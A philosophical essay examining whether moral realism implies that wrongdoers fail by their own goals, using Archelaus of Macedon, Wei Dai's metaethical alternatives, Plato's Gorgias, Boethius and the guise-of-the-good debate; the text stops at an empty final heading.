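# Moral realism and the claim that agents must follow objective values to succeed

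## What the claim says, with a test case

Moral realism is the view that some moral statements are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. If cruelty is wrong, on this view, it is wrong whatever the cruel person, the neighbours or everyone alive thinks of it. Some people also hold the success claim, which is that there is one objective system of value and that agents who act against it fail, or do worse, judged by their own goals. Defenders give very different arguments for this claim, based on the nature of wanting, the nature of action, the growth of knowledge, the need for other people's cooperation, and competition between societies.

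Moral realism alone does not imply that agents must follow objective values to succeed. A realist can consistently hold that a swindler did wrong and that he died rich and contented. The claim also needs a mechanism by which a plan's wrongness, or whatever makes it wrong, causes the plan to fail.

The success claim is easy to confuse with the conversion claim, the view that sufficiently capable agents come to hold the right values. The conversion claim is about what agents end up wanting, while the success claim is about whether they get what they want. A clever, vicious agent could stay vicious whether it fails at everything it tries or gets everything it wants. It is also possible that every capable agent converts and then achieves less because it acts decently. And an ambitious man may keep all his promises only because people who break theirs tend to get stabbed, in which case he acts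 as morality requires but has not converted.

Wei Dai combines the two claims in the first of his *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. In this possibility, there are facts about what preferences one should have, and species that manage to build intergalactic civilizations tend to discover them, so most intelligent beings end up with similar preferences. Occasionally a "paperclip maximizer" arises, an agent that wants only more paperclips for their own sake. Such agents remain a minor presence, or more sophisticated minds take them over. The convergence on similar preferences through discovering these facts expresses the conversion claim, while the fate of the paperclip maximizers expresses the success claim. In Dai's second possibility, moral facts still exist, and most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover them and find them motivating. But that part lacks full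 control, and these beings settle into a compromise between shared moral values and idiosyncratic ones. This second possibility doesn't imply that the idiosyncratic values put anyone at a disadvantage.

One reader of Dai's post pointed out that similar preferences could also arise for other reasons, such as evolution. So even universal agreement in values would not show that moral facts had produced it. The conversion claim also contradicts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

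### Three strengths

Let S(g, p) be how far plan p achieves goal g, for a given agent in given circumstances, on a scale from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success). Let V be the set of plans that the value system permits. The contents of V have to be settled independently of S. If "permitted" simply meant "likely to work", the success claim would be true and empty. The claim then comes in three strengths:

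- *Strong:* every plan outside V fails. For every goal g and every plan q outside V, S(g, q) = 0.
- *Moderate:* for every goal g there is some plan p in V such that S(g, p) ≥ S(g, q) for every plan q outside V.
- *Weak:* plans outside V do worse on average, or in the long run. The mean of S over forbidden plans is lower than its mean over permitted ones, across the goals and circumstances that agents actually have.

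A single burglar who gets home with the silver refutes the strong version. He doesn't refute the moderate version, because its defender can grant that he got the silver and add that some permitted plan would have given him at least as much of what he was after. To refute that, a critic has to find a goal that some forbidden plan serves better than any permitted one, which usually means judging plans that nobody tried. The weak version is compatible with any number of successful burglars, provided that enough others fail. It is also less useful to someone deciding whether to steal, since a thief who knows that the safe is open and the owner is abroad has good reason to think that the average doesn't describe his case.

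The strong version entails the moderate one as long as V contains at least one plan, because if every forbidden plan scores 0, any permitted plan does at least as well. The moderate version does not entail the weak one, despite their names. It compares only the best permitted plan with the best forbidden plan, and V may contain thousands of ineffective plans, such as staying in bed, that lower its average. Anyone who defends the weak version therefore needs to specify which plans go into the average and how much each one counts.

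### The goal of breaking the rule

The goal g*, "do something V forbids", is a counterexample to the moderate version. Every permitted plan scores 0 on g*, and any forbidden plan that the agent carries out scores 1, so no permitted plan does as well. The moderate version is therefore false, and so is the strong version, which entails it. The argument works for any V that forbids at least one thing somebody can do.

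Few people want to do wrong as such, but plenty of more ordinary goals have the same structure. Suppose someone wants to humiliate a blameless colleague for the pleasure of it. On any plausible view of what V forbids, achieving that goal includes doing something forbidden, whatever means they choose.

The quickest reply is to exclude such goals, but it is hard to say which ones. If the defender excludes only g*, the humiliator remains a counterexample. If the defender excludes every goal that some forbidden plan serves better than any permitted one, the moderate version becomes the tautology that permitted plans do as well wherever they do as well. The defender therefore needs an independent reason for the exclusion. The natural candidate is a theory on which nobody can really hold such a goal, so that a person who seems to want the wrong thing for its own sake either wants something else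 or is not acting in the full sense. That is a substantial thesis about minds or action, and it has to cover the humiliator as well as the rare person who has g*.

If the defender says instead that g* is unachievable, then nobody ever does what V forbids, so the success claim applies to no wrongdoers.

A defender could also redefine success, so that S measures what the agent would want on reflection, or what is good for the agent, instead of how well the agent achieves the goal it has. This may be defensible, but it replaces the original claim with a different one unless the defender can show that the new measure was already the agent's own. The last option is to claim only that forbidden plans do worse on average across all the goals that agents have. Hardly anyone has g*, so it barely affects that average. The average has to be taken across goals, because a weak claim about each goal separately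 ("for each goal, forbidden plans do worse on average") fails for g* just as the moderate version does.

### Success at what, and whose

The most common way to redefine success is to measure it by an agent's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them, instead of by how far they achieve their goals. The two can differ. A mother who gives up her life to save her child achieves her goal, and a man who wants nothing except the next drink may get it every time and still have a miserable life. Some philosophers think that welfare consists in getting what one wants, which nearly removes the difference. But for anyone who thinks that welfare consists in pleasure, or in things such as friendship and knowledge, evidence that wrongdoers are unhappy is not yet evidence that they fail to achieve their goals.

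Similarly, a society's success can differ from an individual agent's. If everybody in a town evades taxes, the roads fall apart, yet each evader may still be better off than if he alone had paid. So a finding about which societies flourish does not transfer to their members. A finding about individuals does not transfer to their society either, since a society can do well under a ruler who has done terrible things.

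In Plato's *Gorgias* (W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation), Socrates maintains that a good and honourable man or woman is happy and an unjust one is wretched. His opponent Polus thinks a child could refute this, and offers Archelaus, the king of Macedon, as a counterexample. Asked whether Archelaus is happy, Socrates replies that he doesn't know, because he has never met him, and that he couldn't say whether the Great King of Persia was happy either without knowing how educated and just he was. On this view, Archelaus could achieve all his goals and still be wretched. Whether he failed to achieve them is a separate question, which makes him a good test case for the success claim.

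### Archelaus of Macedon

According to Polus, Archelaus was the son of a slave woman who belonged to his uncle Alcetas, and he had no right to the throne. Archelaus invited Alcetas to court, pretending that he would restore the kingdom his father, Perdiccas, had taken from Alcetas. He got Alcetas and his son Alexander drunk, drove them off by night in a carriage and murdered them both. Then he threw his half-brother, Perdiccas's legitimate son, a boy of about seven, into a well, and told the mother that the child had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus adds, with some sarcasm, that if Archelaus had wanted to be just, he would have gone on serving Alcetas as a slave, and would be happy.

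Panovski and Sarakinski (2024), in *Natural Born Killers*, accept the three killings as historical but regard the details as extremely doubtful. The carriage story resembles a tale in Herodotus, in which an earlier Macedonian king lures Persian envoys with drink and women and kills them. The claim that Archelaus's mother was a slave seems to them like propaganda of a kind that rival claimants in Macedon regularly spread. They cite as counter-evidence a treaty between Athens and Perdiccas, preserved on a damaged stone, which lists Archelaus among the Macedonian signatories as Perdiccas's son and ahead of the sons of Alcetas. Scholars disagree about the date of the stone and about whether the murders happened. Some reject Polus's story entirely, and Müller, a historian whom Panovski and Sarakinski cite, thinks the boy in the well lived to rule as Aeropus II.

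The evidence for Archelaus's reign, from 413 to 399 BC, is firmer. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translation of 1919), credits him with building the fortresses that stood in Macedon when Thucydides wrote, cutting straight roads, and providing more cavalry, arms and other equipment than the eight kings before him had. Chapinal-Heras (2022) notes in *Archelaos I and the development of Macedon* that archaeologists have yet to find hard evidence of the building, but the coins do support the picture of a richer kingdom, since Archelaus resumed minting silver staters of good alloy. He was also lucky that Athens had just lost a fleet in Sicily and badly needed Macedonian timber. In a fragmentary decree, translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Honours for Archelaos, king of Macedon, 407/6 BC (?)*, Athens thanks him for wood and oars and praises him as "a good man".

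Then three members of his court turned on him. In *Politics*, Aristotle says their leader was Decamnichus, whom the king had handed over to the playwright Euripides to be whipped for a remark about Euripides's bad breath. Another, Crataeas, had according to Aristotle always hated his sexual connection with the king, and Archelaus had broken a promise to give him a daughter in marriage. The third, Hellanocrates of Larisa, was still waiting for the king to keep a promise to restore him to his home. The later historian Diodorus reports only that the king was struck accidentally during a hunt. In *The Assassination of Archelaus and the Significance of the Macedonian Royal Hunt*, Greenwalt (2019) prefers the account of Aristotle, who wrote about 75 years after the event and knew the Macedonian court, to that of Diodorus, who wrote more than 300 years after it. Greenwalt accepts that the king died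 during a hunt, but argues that the killers chose the occasion deliberately, because a Macedonian king's legitimacy rested on his reputation for justice and the hunt was one of the rituals that confirmed it. This argument is conjecture, since the passages he quotes from Aristotle don't mention a hunt and the sentence from Diodorus doesn't mention a plot.

If the killings happened, the strong version of the success claim is false, because Archelaus still became king and ruled for about fourteen years. His injustice may eventually have led to his death, but the injustices Aristotle lists are a whipping, a hated liaison and some broken promises. As far as Aristotle reports, none of the three conspirators was avenging Alcetas, Alexander or the boy.

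The verdict also depends on which goals he had, and no source records them directly. He evidently wanted the throne. He seems to have wanted an orderly succession as well, since Aristotle explains the younger daughter's marriage as the king's attempt to keep his son Amyntas from quarrelling with his son by Cleopatra. He failed to secure one. Greenwalt takes the favoured son to be Orestes, who reigned only briefly before he too was murdered, and counts six years of civil war after Archelaus's death. So the kingdom's fortunes did not simply follow the king's either, since Macedon grew stronger under Archelaus, who was probably a murderer, and fell into disorder after he died.

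How the moderate version applies to Archelaus depends on what else he could have done. If Polus is right about his birth, justice would have kept him a slave, no permitted plan led to the throne, and "be king of Macedon" was for him a goal much like g*. If Panovski and Sarakinski are right about the treaty, he was a recognised son with a high place at court, in a kingdom where the rules of succession were at best ill-defined, and he might have become king without killing anyone. But they also suppose that Alcetas's side was contesting his succession, and they find chaos, and often open bloodshed, at virtually every change of ruler from Perdiccas II to Philip II, so a king who had harmed nobody could easily have died the same way, and sooner.

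## Which theories of ethics imply the claim

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Its theories differ on whether wrongness can cause a plan to fail, as a guard waking up can, or can cause anything at all. None of the main theories implies the success claim without a further premise, and that premise differs a good deal from one theory to the next.

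### Non-naturalist realism and facts that cause nothing

Non-naturalist realists hold that moral facts exist but are not part of the natural, causal order. G.E. Moore is the standard example, and Derek Parfit and David Enoch are recent ones. Moore's best-known argument applies to any natural property proposed as the meaning of "good", such as being pleasant. Someone who understands the words can grant that a thing is pleasant and still wonder whether it is good, but cannot grant that a man is a bachelor and still wonder whether he is unmarried. Moore concluded that goodness is not a natural property. Parfit calls normative truths "irreducibly normative", and according to *What is Moorean Non naturalism*, Enoch treats them as a different kind of stuff from anything science describes.

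Schechter, in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, is himself tempted by a strong form of this view, and he accepts as a consequence that moral facts do not cause natural facts. That is enough for a short argument:

1. A plan fails because of natural events and conditions.
2. If non-naturalist realism is true, moral facts do not cause natural events or conditions.
3. So, if non-naturalist realism is true, a plan's wrongness does not cause it to fail.

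In Polus's story, Archelaus's chances of getting the throne depended on how much Alcetas drank, how dark the night was, and whether a mother believed a lie about her son's death. Under non-naturalist realism, the wrongness of the killings is not an additional cause, so it doesn't change those chances. Every wicked plan might still fail for natural reasons, so the theory doesn't refute the success claim, but on its own it gives no reason to expect such failures.

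A critic might object that the second premise depends on how one defines "natural". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists eight definitions of a natural property, only one of which is that it confers causal powers. Ingram (2016), in *Robustness in Moral Reality*, prefers to define natural properties as those that the methods of the natural or social sciences can discover. That definition alone does not imply that non-natural properties lack causal powers. But if wrongness regularly made conspiracies collapse, a political scientist with good enough records could discover the pattern, and it would then be hard to maintain that the sciences could not discover wrongness.

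Another objection to the first premise is that a fact can rule out a plan without causing anything. For example, arithmetic explains why nobody can divide seventeen coins equally among three sons. If moral facts resemble mathematical ones, perhaps they can block plans in the same way. But arithmetic blocks the division by making it impossible, whereas morality forbids acts that people can perform.

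The non-naturalist has a better reply in supervenience, the principle that things cannot differ in one respect without differing in some other (Vayrynen 2016). In ethics, this means that the murder of Alcetas could not have been permissible if every natural detail had been the same. Wrongness therefore always comes with natural features, such as a betrayed guest or a dead child, and these do have effects, as when bereaved relatives take revenge. So a non-naturalist can hold the success claim by adding that the features which make acts wrong also tend to make them fail. But the prediction of failure then comes entirely from the added premise, which someone who believes in no moral facts could also accept. *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, which defends non-naturalism, gives the two kinds of property similar roles, in that non-natural properties "mark" the natural properties that it is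 correct for people to respond to.

Supervenience also explains why the argument above is about causes and not about how Archelaus would have fared if murder had been permissible. If basic moral truths are necessary, murder could not have been permissible, and on the orthodox account that Schechter mentions, every conditional with an impossible "if" clause is trivially true. It would then be true that Archelaus would have had the same prospects if murder had been permissible, but also true that he would have had worse ones, so neither conditional could support the argument.

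### Moral facts and the people who believe them

Facts that cause nothing can still make a difference if people know them and act on that knowledge, and their inertness doesn't obviously prevent this. Philosophers once took seriously the idea that knowledge requires a causal connection with what is known, but Schechter points out that we can know there will be a newspaper tomorrow, although it has had no effect on us. Unlike a moral fact, a belief about right and wrong is an ordinary psychological state, which can cause people to act. For example, a courtier may leave a door unlocked for assassins because he believes that the king did wrong to drown a child.

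However, these effects come from the belief, and a false belief would have the same effects. If a town thinks that lending money at interest is wrong, the moneylender will lose friends even if it isn't. To reach the success claim, a non-naturalist has to add that people's moral beliefs are mostly true. Schechter considers five objections, and he regards the difficulty of explaining why these beliefs would be mostly true as by far the most pressing.

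Enoch has suggested an explanation that needs no causal link. Natural selection "aims at" survival, and survival is good, so the motivational tendencies that evolution gave people, from which their moral beliefs grew, direct them roughly towards what is good. If this explanation works, it connects value with one kind of success, because survival is both favoured by evolution and good. But it shows only that survival has some value. On this account, a man who survives by killing a rival's child has secured something good, and the account does not imply that he will suffer for the killing.

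The believers must also care enough to act and have the power to do so. Motivational internalism, the view that judging an act wrong necessarily gives some motivation against it, helps only a little with the first condition and not with the second, because that motivation may be weaker than the desire to keep one's job. Athens, for example, called Archelaus a good man when it needed timber for its ships.

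A sceptic can extend the chain to seven conditions. For agents to do what is objectively best, there must be a moral truth, and it must be possible to find and recognise. The agents must then find something they take to be that truth, accept it however counterintuitive it is, and be right about it. They must also act on it competently and never drift away from it. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all seven holding would be about 21%. The sceptic adds that agents who met all seven might still lose out to others. A state that wants only territory can spend everything on ships and weapons, while a rival that wants to settle new land only in morally acceptable ways must spend something on making sure that it does. On this argument, the moral truth has almost no effect on what will happen, and any effect it does have may be to put the agents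 who follow it at a disadvantage.

The first half of the argument uses too strict a standard. The seven conditions are for complete and permanent compliance, and people who meet only some of them can still be influenced by moral truth. A judge who understands only part of what is wrong with torture may still prevent some of it. A defender can answer the second half by saying that whatever ability lets a civilization discover moral truths also gave it logic and science, without which it would never have become powerful. But anyone who has logic and science can use them, and conquerors have committed massacres with the better ships and guns that came from them. The defender therefore needs to show that nobody can have the ability in full without also being moved by the moral truths it uncovers, which is a form of the conversion claim.

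### Wei Dai's six alternatives

Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* takes this last assumption as one possibility among several. The six are arranged roughly from the most normative facts to none, and Dai attaches a label from academic philosophy to each:

1. *Realist and internalist.* There are facts about what everyone should prefer, and successful civilizations tend to discover them.
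2. *Realist and externalist.* Such facts exist, but most minds follow them only in part.
3. *Relativist.* There are no facts about what everyone should value. There are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into proper preferences, and different people who do it correctly may end up with different ones.
4. *Subjectivist.* There are no facts of that kind either, but each person's reflection settles on a stable result, which that person can reasonably call their real values.
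5. *Moral anti-realist.* Reflection doesn't settle. Where it leads may depend on the order in which someone meets the arguments, or on whether they have had coffee. There are still facts about what is rational.
6. *Normative anti-realist.* There are no normative facts at all, even about rationality. It may turn out, for instance, that no theory of decision does better than every other in every situation.

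Only the first two theories include one system of value that applies to everyone, so the other four rule out the success claim. Only the first theory comes close to the claim, because it combines the thesis that there are facts about what to prefer with a separate thesis about who succeeds.

Moral realism does not support the claim that agents must follow objective values to succeed. Dai compares facts about what to prefer with facts about which decision theory to use or which prior to have (a prior is the set of probabilities one starts from before seeing evidence). It is reasonable to compare them on whether such facts exist, but getting them wrong has different effects. A gambler with a bad prior can expect to lose money, which is a failure by his own standards, while a gambler with a good prior and the wrong preferences can expect to win money and spend it on the wrong things. Likewise,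 if more sophisticated minds take over the paperclip maximizers, that shows that sophistication helps agents win. It shows that bad values are a disadvantage only if agents with bad values are usually less sophisticated.

Civilizations might discover what to prefer only once they were rich enough to support a great many philosophers, so right values could accompany success without having contributed to it. The benefits of getting along with others cannot provide the mechanism for the first alternative either, because Dai says that he is concerned with what one should value, not with cooperation, and he excludes the possibility that preferences merge through a grand bargain. One commenter on the post rejected internalism outright. The commenter considers a fact that would motivate every possible mind to be an illusion, which arises when people mistake a fact's power to motivate them for a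 property of the fact itself.

### Theories that give moral facts causes and effects

Naturalist realists avoid the problem of inert facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) defines the view as the version of moral realism on which moral facts are natural facts. For example, if an institution's injustice consists in its neglect of some people's interests, then that injustice can cause riots. Peter Railton has developed a causal account of moral facts along these lines.

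But wrongness can have effects without hurting the wrongdoer. Suppose that an act is wrong when it does more harm than good overall, and that a factory owner saves £1 million by dumping waste in a river, at a cost of £5 million to the towns downstream. The act is wrong, and its wrongness consists in natural facts about poisoned water. But the owner bears none of the £5 million unless the towns can make him pay. Cruelty may even help a tyrant, because it frightens people into obedience. So the naturalist still has to show that wrongdoing usually harms the agent more than it benefits them.

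Some naturalists identify goodness with the agent's own flourishing, an idea with roots in Aristotle. On this view, wrongdoing reduces the agent's welfare by definition, but wrongdoers may still achieve their goals, since they were not necessarily aiming to flourish. A naturalist who went further and identified right action with whatever achieves the agent's goals would make the success claim trivially true.

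Constitutivists hold that norms bind agents because following them is part of what it is to act. Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard have both argued from the nature of action to moral requirements. If they are right, an immoral agent violates a standard that it cannot disown. That seems like a kind of failure, but the agent may still get what it wants. Similarly, a chess player who moves a bishop along a rank has stopped playing chess, but he may still win the prize money if nobody notices. To show that agents must follow objective values to succeed, constitutivists have to add that agents who violate the norms of action get less of what they want.

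Humean constructivists, of whom Sharon Street is the best-known example, hold that what a person has reason to do follows from what that person already values. Acting against one's values then means, almost by definition, doing worse by one's own standards. But there is no longer one system of values for everybody. If Archelaus valued only power, and valued it consistently, the Humean constructivist cannot tell him that he made a mistake in killing for it. Humean constructivism therefore provides the link to success that non-naturalist realism lacks, but gives up the objectivity that non-naturalist realism has and the success claim needs. A Humean could recover that objectivity by showing that all agents' values, properly worked out, condemn the same acts, but this would be a surprising discovery about agents, and Humean constructivism gives no reason to expect it.

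### Expressivism, error theory and a God who enforces

Expressivists think that moral sentences express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe facts. They can still call moral sentences true. Simon Blackburn, whom Ingram cites as a representative of this approach, uses a deflationary notion of truth, on which to say that "murder is wrong" is true is just to say that murder is wrong. An expressivist can therefore make the success claim and mean something like disapproval of certain acts together with a prediction that they will backfire. The disapproval is not evidence for the prediction, so the prediction needs evidence of its own.

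Error theorists, following J.L. Mackie, agree with Moore about what moral words are supposed to refer to, but deny that any such thing exists. If nothing is right or wrong, no plan can fail because it is wrong. An error theorist can still believe that people who do what others call wrong generally fail, just as an atheist can believe that churchgoers live longer.

Theism offers the most powerful mechanism, because an omnipotent God could make every forbidden plan fail. This requires God to enforce morality, which is separate from the better-known theory that to be right is to be commanded by God. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) classifies that theory as neither clearly naturalist nor clearly non-naturalist, since non-naturalists generally hold that moral properties belong in a category of their own. God might issue commands without enforcing them, or might punish acts that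 are wrong for reasons unrelated to any command. In the second case, even a non-naturalist realist could accept the success claim, because God would cause the failures that moral facts could not cause themselves.

The timing of the enforcement also matters. If the view is that God thwarts wrongdoers during their lives, a murderer who holds a stolen throne for fourteen years is evidence against it. Punishment after death is compatible with any amount of success in life, but the murderer still gets what he killed for. The punishment would reduce his welfare, but would frustrate his goals only if they included how he fares after death, as most people's would if they expected an afterlife.

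### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.1% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26.1% toward anti-realism. On motivation, 41.0% favoured internalism and 39.3% externalism. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* adds that 11.7% were undecided and that 6.3% thought the question too unclear to answer. Internalism had been ahead in 2009, by 34.9% to 29.8%, but among comparable departments in 2020 externalism led by 33.2% to 29.6%. (These shares are lower because they count people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.)

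About a thousand philosophers answered a separate question about more specific theories of morality. Among them, 31.6% chose naturalist realism, 26.6% non-naturalism, 20.8% constructivism, 10.6% expressivism and 5.3% error theory. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so some of these groups overlap.

The survey is poor evidence about the success claim. None of these questions was about whether wrongdoers fail, and a philosopher can be a realist of either kind and still think that many wrongdoers prosper. There is also no consensus on what "realism" means, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. The two headline figures don't show how many philosophers combine realism with internalism, as Dai's first alternative does. If the same people had answered both questions, the overlap could be anywhere from 3% to 41%. Even someone who holds both views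 is committed only to some motivation against wrongdoing, which a stronger motive may override. Only 18.9% accepted or leaned toward theism, the position with the most direct means of enforcement.

| Position | What moral facts can cause | Premise still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | Nothing | The natural features that make acts wrong also make them fail, or people reliably detect wrongdoing and have the will and power to stop it |
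| Naturalist realism | Ordinary effects, such as unrest | These effects usually fall on the wrongdoer and outweigh the gains |
| Constitutivism | Nothing beyond what agents do in following or violating the norms | Agents who violate the norms of action achieve less of what they want |
| Humean constructivism | Whatever a person's own values lead that person to do | Everyone's values, worked out consistently, condemn the same acts |
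| Expressivism | Nothing in their own right, though moral attitudes lead to blame and punishment | The acts that the speaker condemns do in fact backfire |
| Error theory | Nothing, because there are none | None would help, since there is no objective value system to act against |
| Theism with enforcement | Whatever God brings about in response to them | God exists and punishes wrongdoing in a way that defeats the wrongdoer's own goals |

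## The argument that wrongdoers never get what they really want

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that wrongdoers don't get what they really want, even when their plans succeed. A tyrant may carry out a murder exactly as he intended, but Socrates thinks he still hasn't got what he wanted, because everybody wants the good and murder is no way to get it. If Socrates is right, nobody really has the goal of doing wrong for its own sake, so that goal is not a counterexample to the claim that agents must follow objective values to succeed. This argument depends only on the nature of wanting, unlike Plato's argument in the *Republic* that even a band of thieves needs some justice among its members, or Christine Korsgaard's argument, which draws on Plato, about what it takes to act at all.

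### Socrates against Polus

Polus admires orators because, like despots, they can have anyone they please killed, banished or stripped of his property. Socrates answers, in Plato's dialogue, that orators and despots have the least power of anyone in their cities, since they do practically nothing they want to do, although they do whatever they think best. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Power is good for whoever has it. Doing what one thinks best without intelligence is not good, so power must be the ability to do what one really wants.
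2. When people do one thing for the sake of another, what they want is the second thing. A patient who takes unpleasant medicine wants health, and a merchant who risks a voyage wants wealth.
3. Killing, banishing and confiscating are not good in themselves. People do them because they think that they will be better off.
4. So people want to do these things only if they really are better off for doing them.
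5. A despot who has someone killed, thinking that this is better for him when it is worse, does what he thinks best but not what he wants.
6. So that despot does not have great power.

This covers only despots who are mistaken about their own interests. One who correctly judged that a murder would benefit him would be doing what he wanted, and would have power by Socrates's definition. To reach the conclusion that unjust rulers in general are weak, Socrates needs a further premise:

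7. Acting unjustly always makes the agent worse off.

Socrates asserts almost at once that wrongdoing is the greatest of evils, and adds that he would rather suffer wrong than do it. Polus answers that Archelaus seems plainly happy, and then tries a harder case, in which a man is caught plotting to make himself despot. The authorities rack and castrate him, burn out his eyes, torture his wife and children in front of him and finally crucify him. Polus asks whether this man would really be happier than if he had escaped, seized power and lived out his life as a ruler whom everyone envied. Socrates replies that neither man would be happy, but that the successful despot would be more wretched. Polus laughs at him and tells him to ask anyone present. Socrates says that counting witnesses is a method for law courts, and that he needs only one witness, Polus himself.

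Plato has Socrates win Polus over with an argument about shame. Polus thinks that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but admits that doing it is "fouler", or more shameful. Socrates gets him to agree that things are fair because they are pleasant or beneficial, and foul because they are painful or bad. Since doing wrong is fouler than suffering it but not more painful, it must be worse, and nobody would choose what is worse.

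Polus gives in too early, because he and Socrates haven't settled who wrongdoing is worse for. One of Socrates's examples is a beautiful body, which pleases the people who look at it. By the same reasoning, murder could be foul because of what it does to the victim and the city. Polus could grant all of that and still think the murderer benefited from the murder, so premise 7 remains unproven.

### Boethius on the weakness of the wicked

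Boethius, a Roman statesman of the sixth century, wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* in prison, and he had his own reasons for wanting Socrates to be right. In the book he complains to Philosophy, who visits him in the form of a woman, that wickedness flourishes while good people suffer the punishments that criminals deserve. Her reply in Book IV, prose 2, borrows openly from the *Gorgias*:

1. Every human action requires will and power. Anyone who wants something and fails to get it lacks the power to get it.
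2. Everybody, good or bad, wants happiness, and happiness is the good. So everybody wants the good.
3. People become good by attaining the good.
4. So bad people have not attained it, since otherwise they would not be bad.
5. So bad people lack the power to get what they want, while good people have it.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and the word "good" changes its meaning halfway through that premise. A miser who finds a pot of gold has attained something good, at least in his own view, but he is still a miser. Boethius has a theological reason for the premise. He and Philosophy have already agreed that God, happiness and the good are the same thing, so nobody can be happy without becoming in some way divine. A reader who accepts this can easily accept the rest of the argument, but it already contains nearly everything the argument was supposed to prove.

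Philosophy also compares the wicked to someone who tries to walk on his hands because he cannot use his feet. Good people seek the good through the virtues, which are its natural means, while bad people seek it through greed and lust. But a man who walks on his hands may well get across the room, so the comparison shows only that vice is an awkward way to reach the good, and Boethius needs to show that vice cannot reach it.

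Boethius then asks why anyone abandons virtue. Some people don't know what is good, and others know but can't resist their passions. He regards both as forms of weakness. He adds that some people may reject the good knowingly and willingly. He thinks these people cease to exist as men, just as a corpse is a dead man but not a man. Yet in prose 6 of the same book he writes that even the wicked do nothing for the sake of evil, since they are seeking good and have lost their way. If so, nobody rejects the good as such. If some people do reject it, premise 2 is false of them, and it is hard to see what they have failed to get.

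### Whether everyone aims at the good

Philosophers call the thesis behind both arguments "the guise of the good". In *Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum (2013) describes it as the view that agents think of whatever they desire or pursue as good in some way.

The argument starts from desires that make no sense. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. She thought this was nonsense unless he could point to something desirable about having the mud. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios. This disposition might cause him to turn them on, but it doesn't give him a reason to, as wanting to hear the news would. Defenders conclude that explaining an action as intentional means showing what good the agent saw in it.

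Donald Davidson gave a more technical argument, which Velleman (1992) sets out and attacks in *The Guise of the Good*. A cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. For his action to follow from his attitudes as a conclusion follows from premises, he needs both the premise "sage will improve the taste" and something like "it is desirable to improve the taste". Davidson takes the second premise to be the natural expression of the cook's desire.

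An obvious difficulty is that people want things they don't believe to be good. Gary Watson described a squash player who, while losing, has an urge to smash his racket into his opponent but needn't see any value in doing so. Tenenbaum answers that a desire resembles an appearance more than a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, and hitting the opponent can look good in the same way to a player who knows it isn't. This also helps explain how small children can want things before they have a word or concept for "good", since things can still appear good to them.

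The critics' better cases are of people who want something because it is bad. Augustine said he stole pears with no motive except wickedness. Michael Stocker wrote in 1979 that the view that only the good attracts is "clearly and simply false", and *Goodness and Desire* (Boyle and Lavin, 2009) quotes him as typical of the critics. Velleman builds on Stocker by comparing desire with belief. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because believing involves trying to get the truth right, and this sentence presents itself as false. One can only assume it for the sake of argument. If desire involved trying to get the good right, wanting something under the description "bad" would be equally impossible. But people do want such things, for instance in self-destructive moods. Velleman concludes that desire aims only at what is attainable.

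Velleman's most famous example is Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who resolves, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe could make sense of this by supposing that Satan despises goodness as slavish and values his own liberty. Velleman replies that this Satan pursues liberty and glory, which are goods, and has become "a rather sappy Satan". He also describes a man in despair who smashes crockery. The man isn't doing it to feel better, and he would stop if it struck him as a good thing to do, even for someone in his state.

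A determined defender can still find some good in each of these cases, such as the relief of letting go or the fact that the crockery fits the mood. Tenenbaum admits that trading examples leads to a stalemate. But if a defender counts every motive as seeing some good in the act, the thesis becomes unfalsifiable and gives no information about what Satan or Archelaus wants.

Kieran Setiya's argument doesn't depend on examples. Everyone agrees that a person can act for a reason that does nothing to show the act to be good. So it can be true both that John is smoking because he is bored and that his boredom gives him no reason to think smoking is good in any way. Setiya argues that if both can be true, John could believe both. Tenenbaum replies that two statements can be compatible and still be impossible to believe together, as with "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". This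 is a fair point about the logic, but hardly anyone says the sentence about the rain and means it, whereas smokers fairly often say things like "I'm smoking because I'm bored, but that's no reason to think smoking is good in any way". The defender would have to show that they are all confused or insincere.

Even if the thesis survives these objections, it is too weak for Socrates and Boethius. Tenenbaum stresses that thinking something good is different from thinking it morally good, so even a psychopath is no counterexample, provided that he sees some good in what he does. Archelaus fits the thesis if he saw glory in being king. Step 4 of Socrates's argument requires the much stronger claim that people want a thing only on condition that it really is good for them. The examples of the mud and the stew don't support that claim.

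Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, goes further than most toward Plato's view. He argues that people can be wrong about whether a thing has the desirable character they see in it, but not about whether that character is desirable, so they always desire one of the real forms of good. But if glory is one of those forms, and the throne did bring glory, then Archelaus was right about the throne and got the good he wanted, even if the murders deprived him of greater goods.

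Some critics, including Peter Railton and Velleman in later work, raise a dilemma that is especially serious for Plato. If "the good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, it is false that everybody aims at it in everything they do. If it means whatever people aim at, the thesis is trivial. Tenenbaum and Philip Clark think the thesis can avoid both problems. Clark, for example, suggests that everyone who deliberates has to aim at a good life in a general sense, which leaves open what that life contains. This may rescue the thesis, but it doesn't help Socrates, whose conclusion depends on the good life containing justice. It is more plausible that everyone aims at the good when the good is less definite, but then there is also less reason to think that murderers fail to achieve it.

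### What Archelaus got

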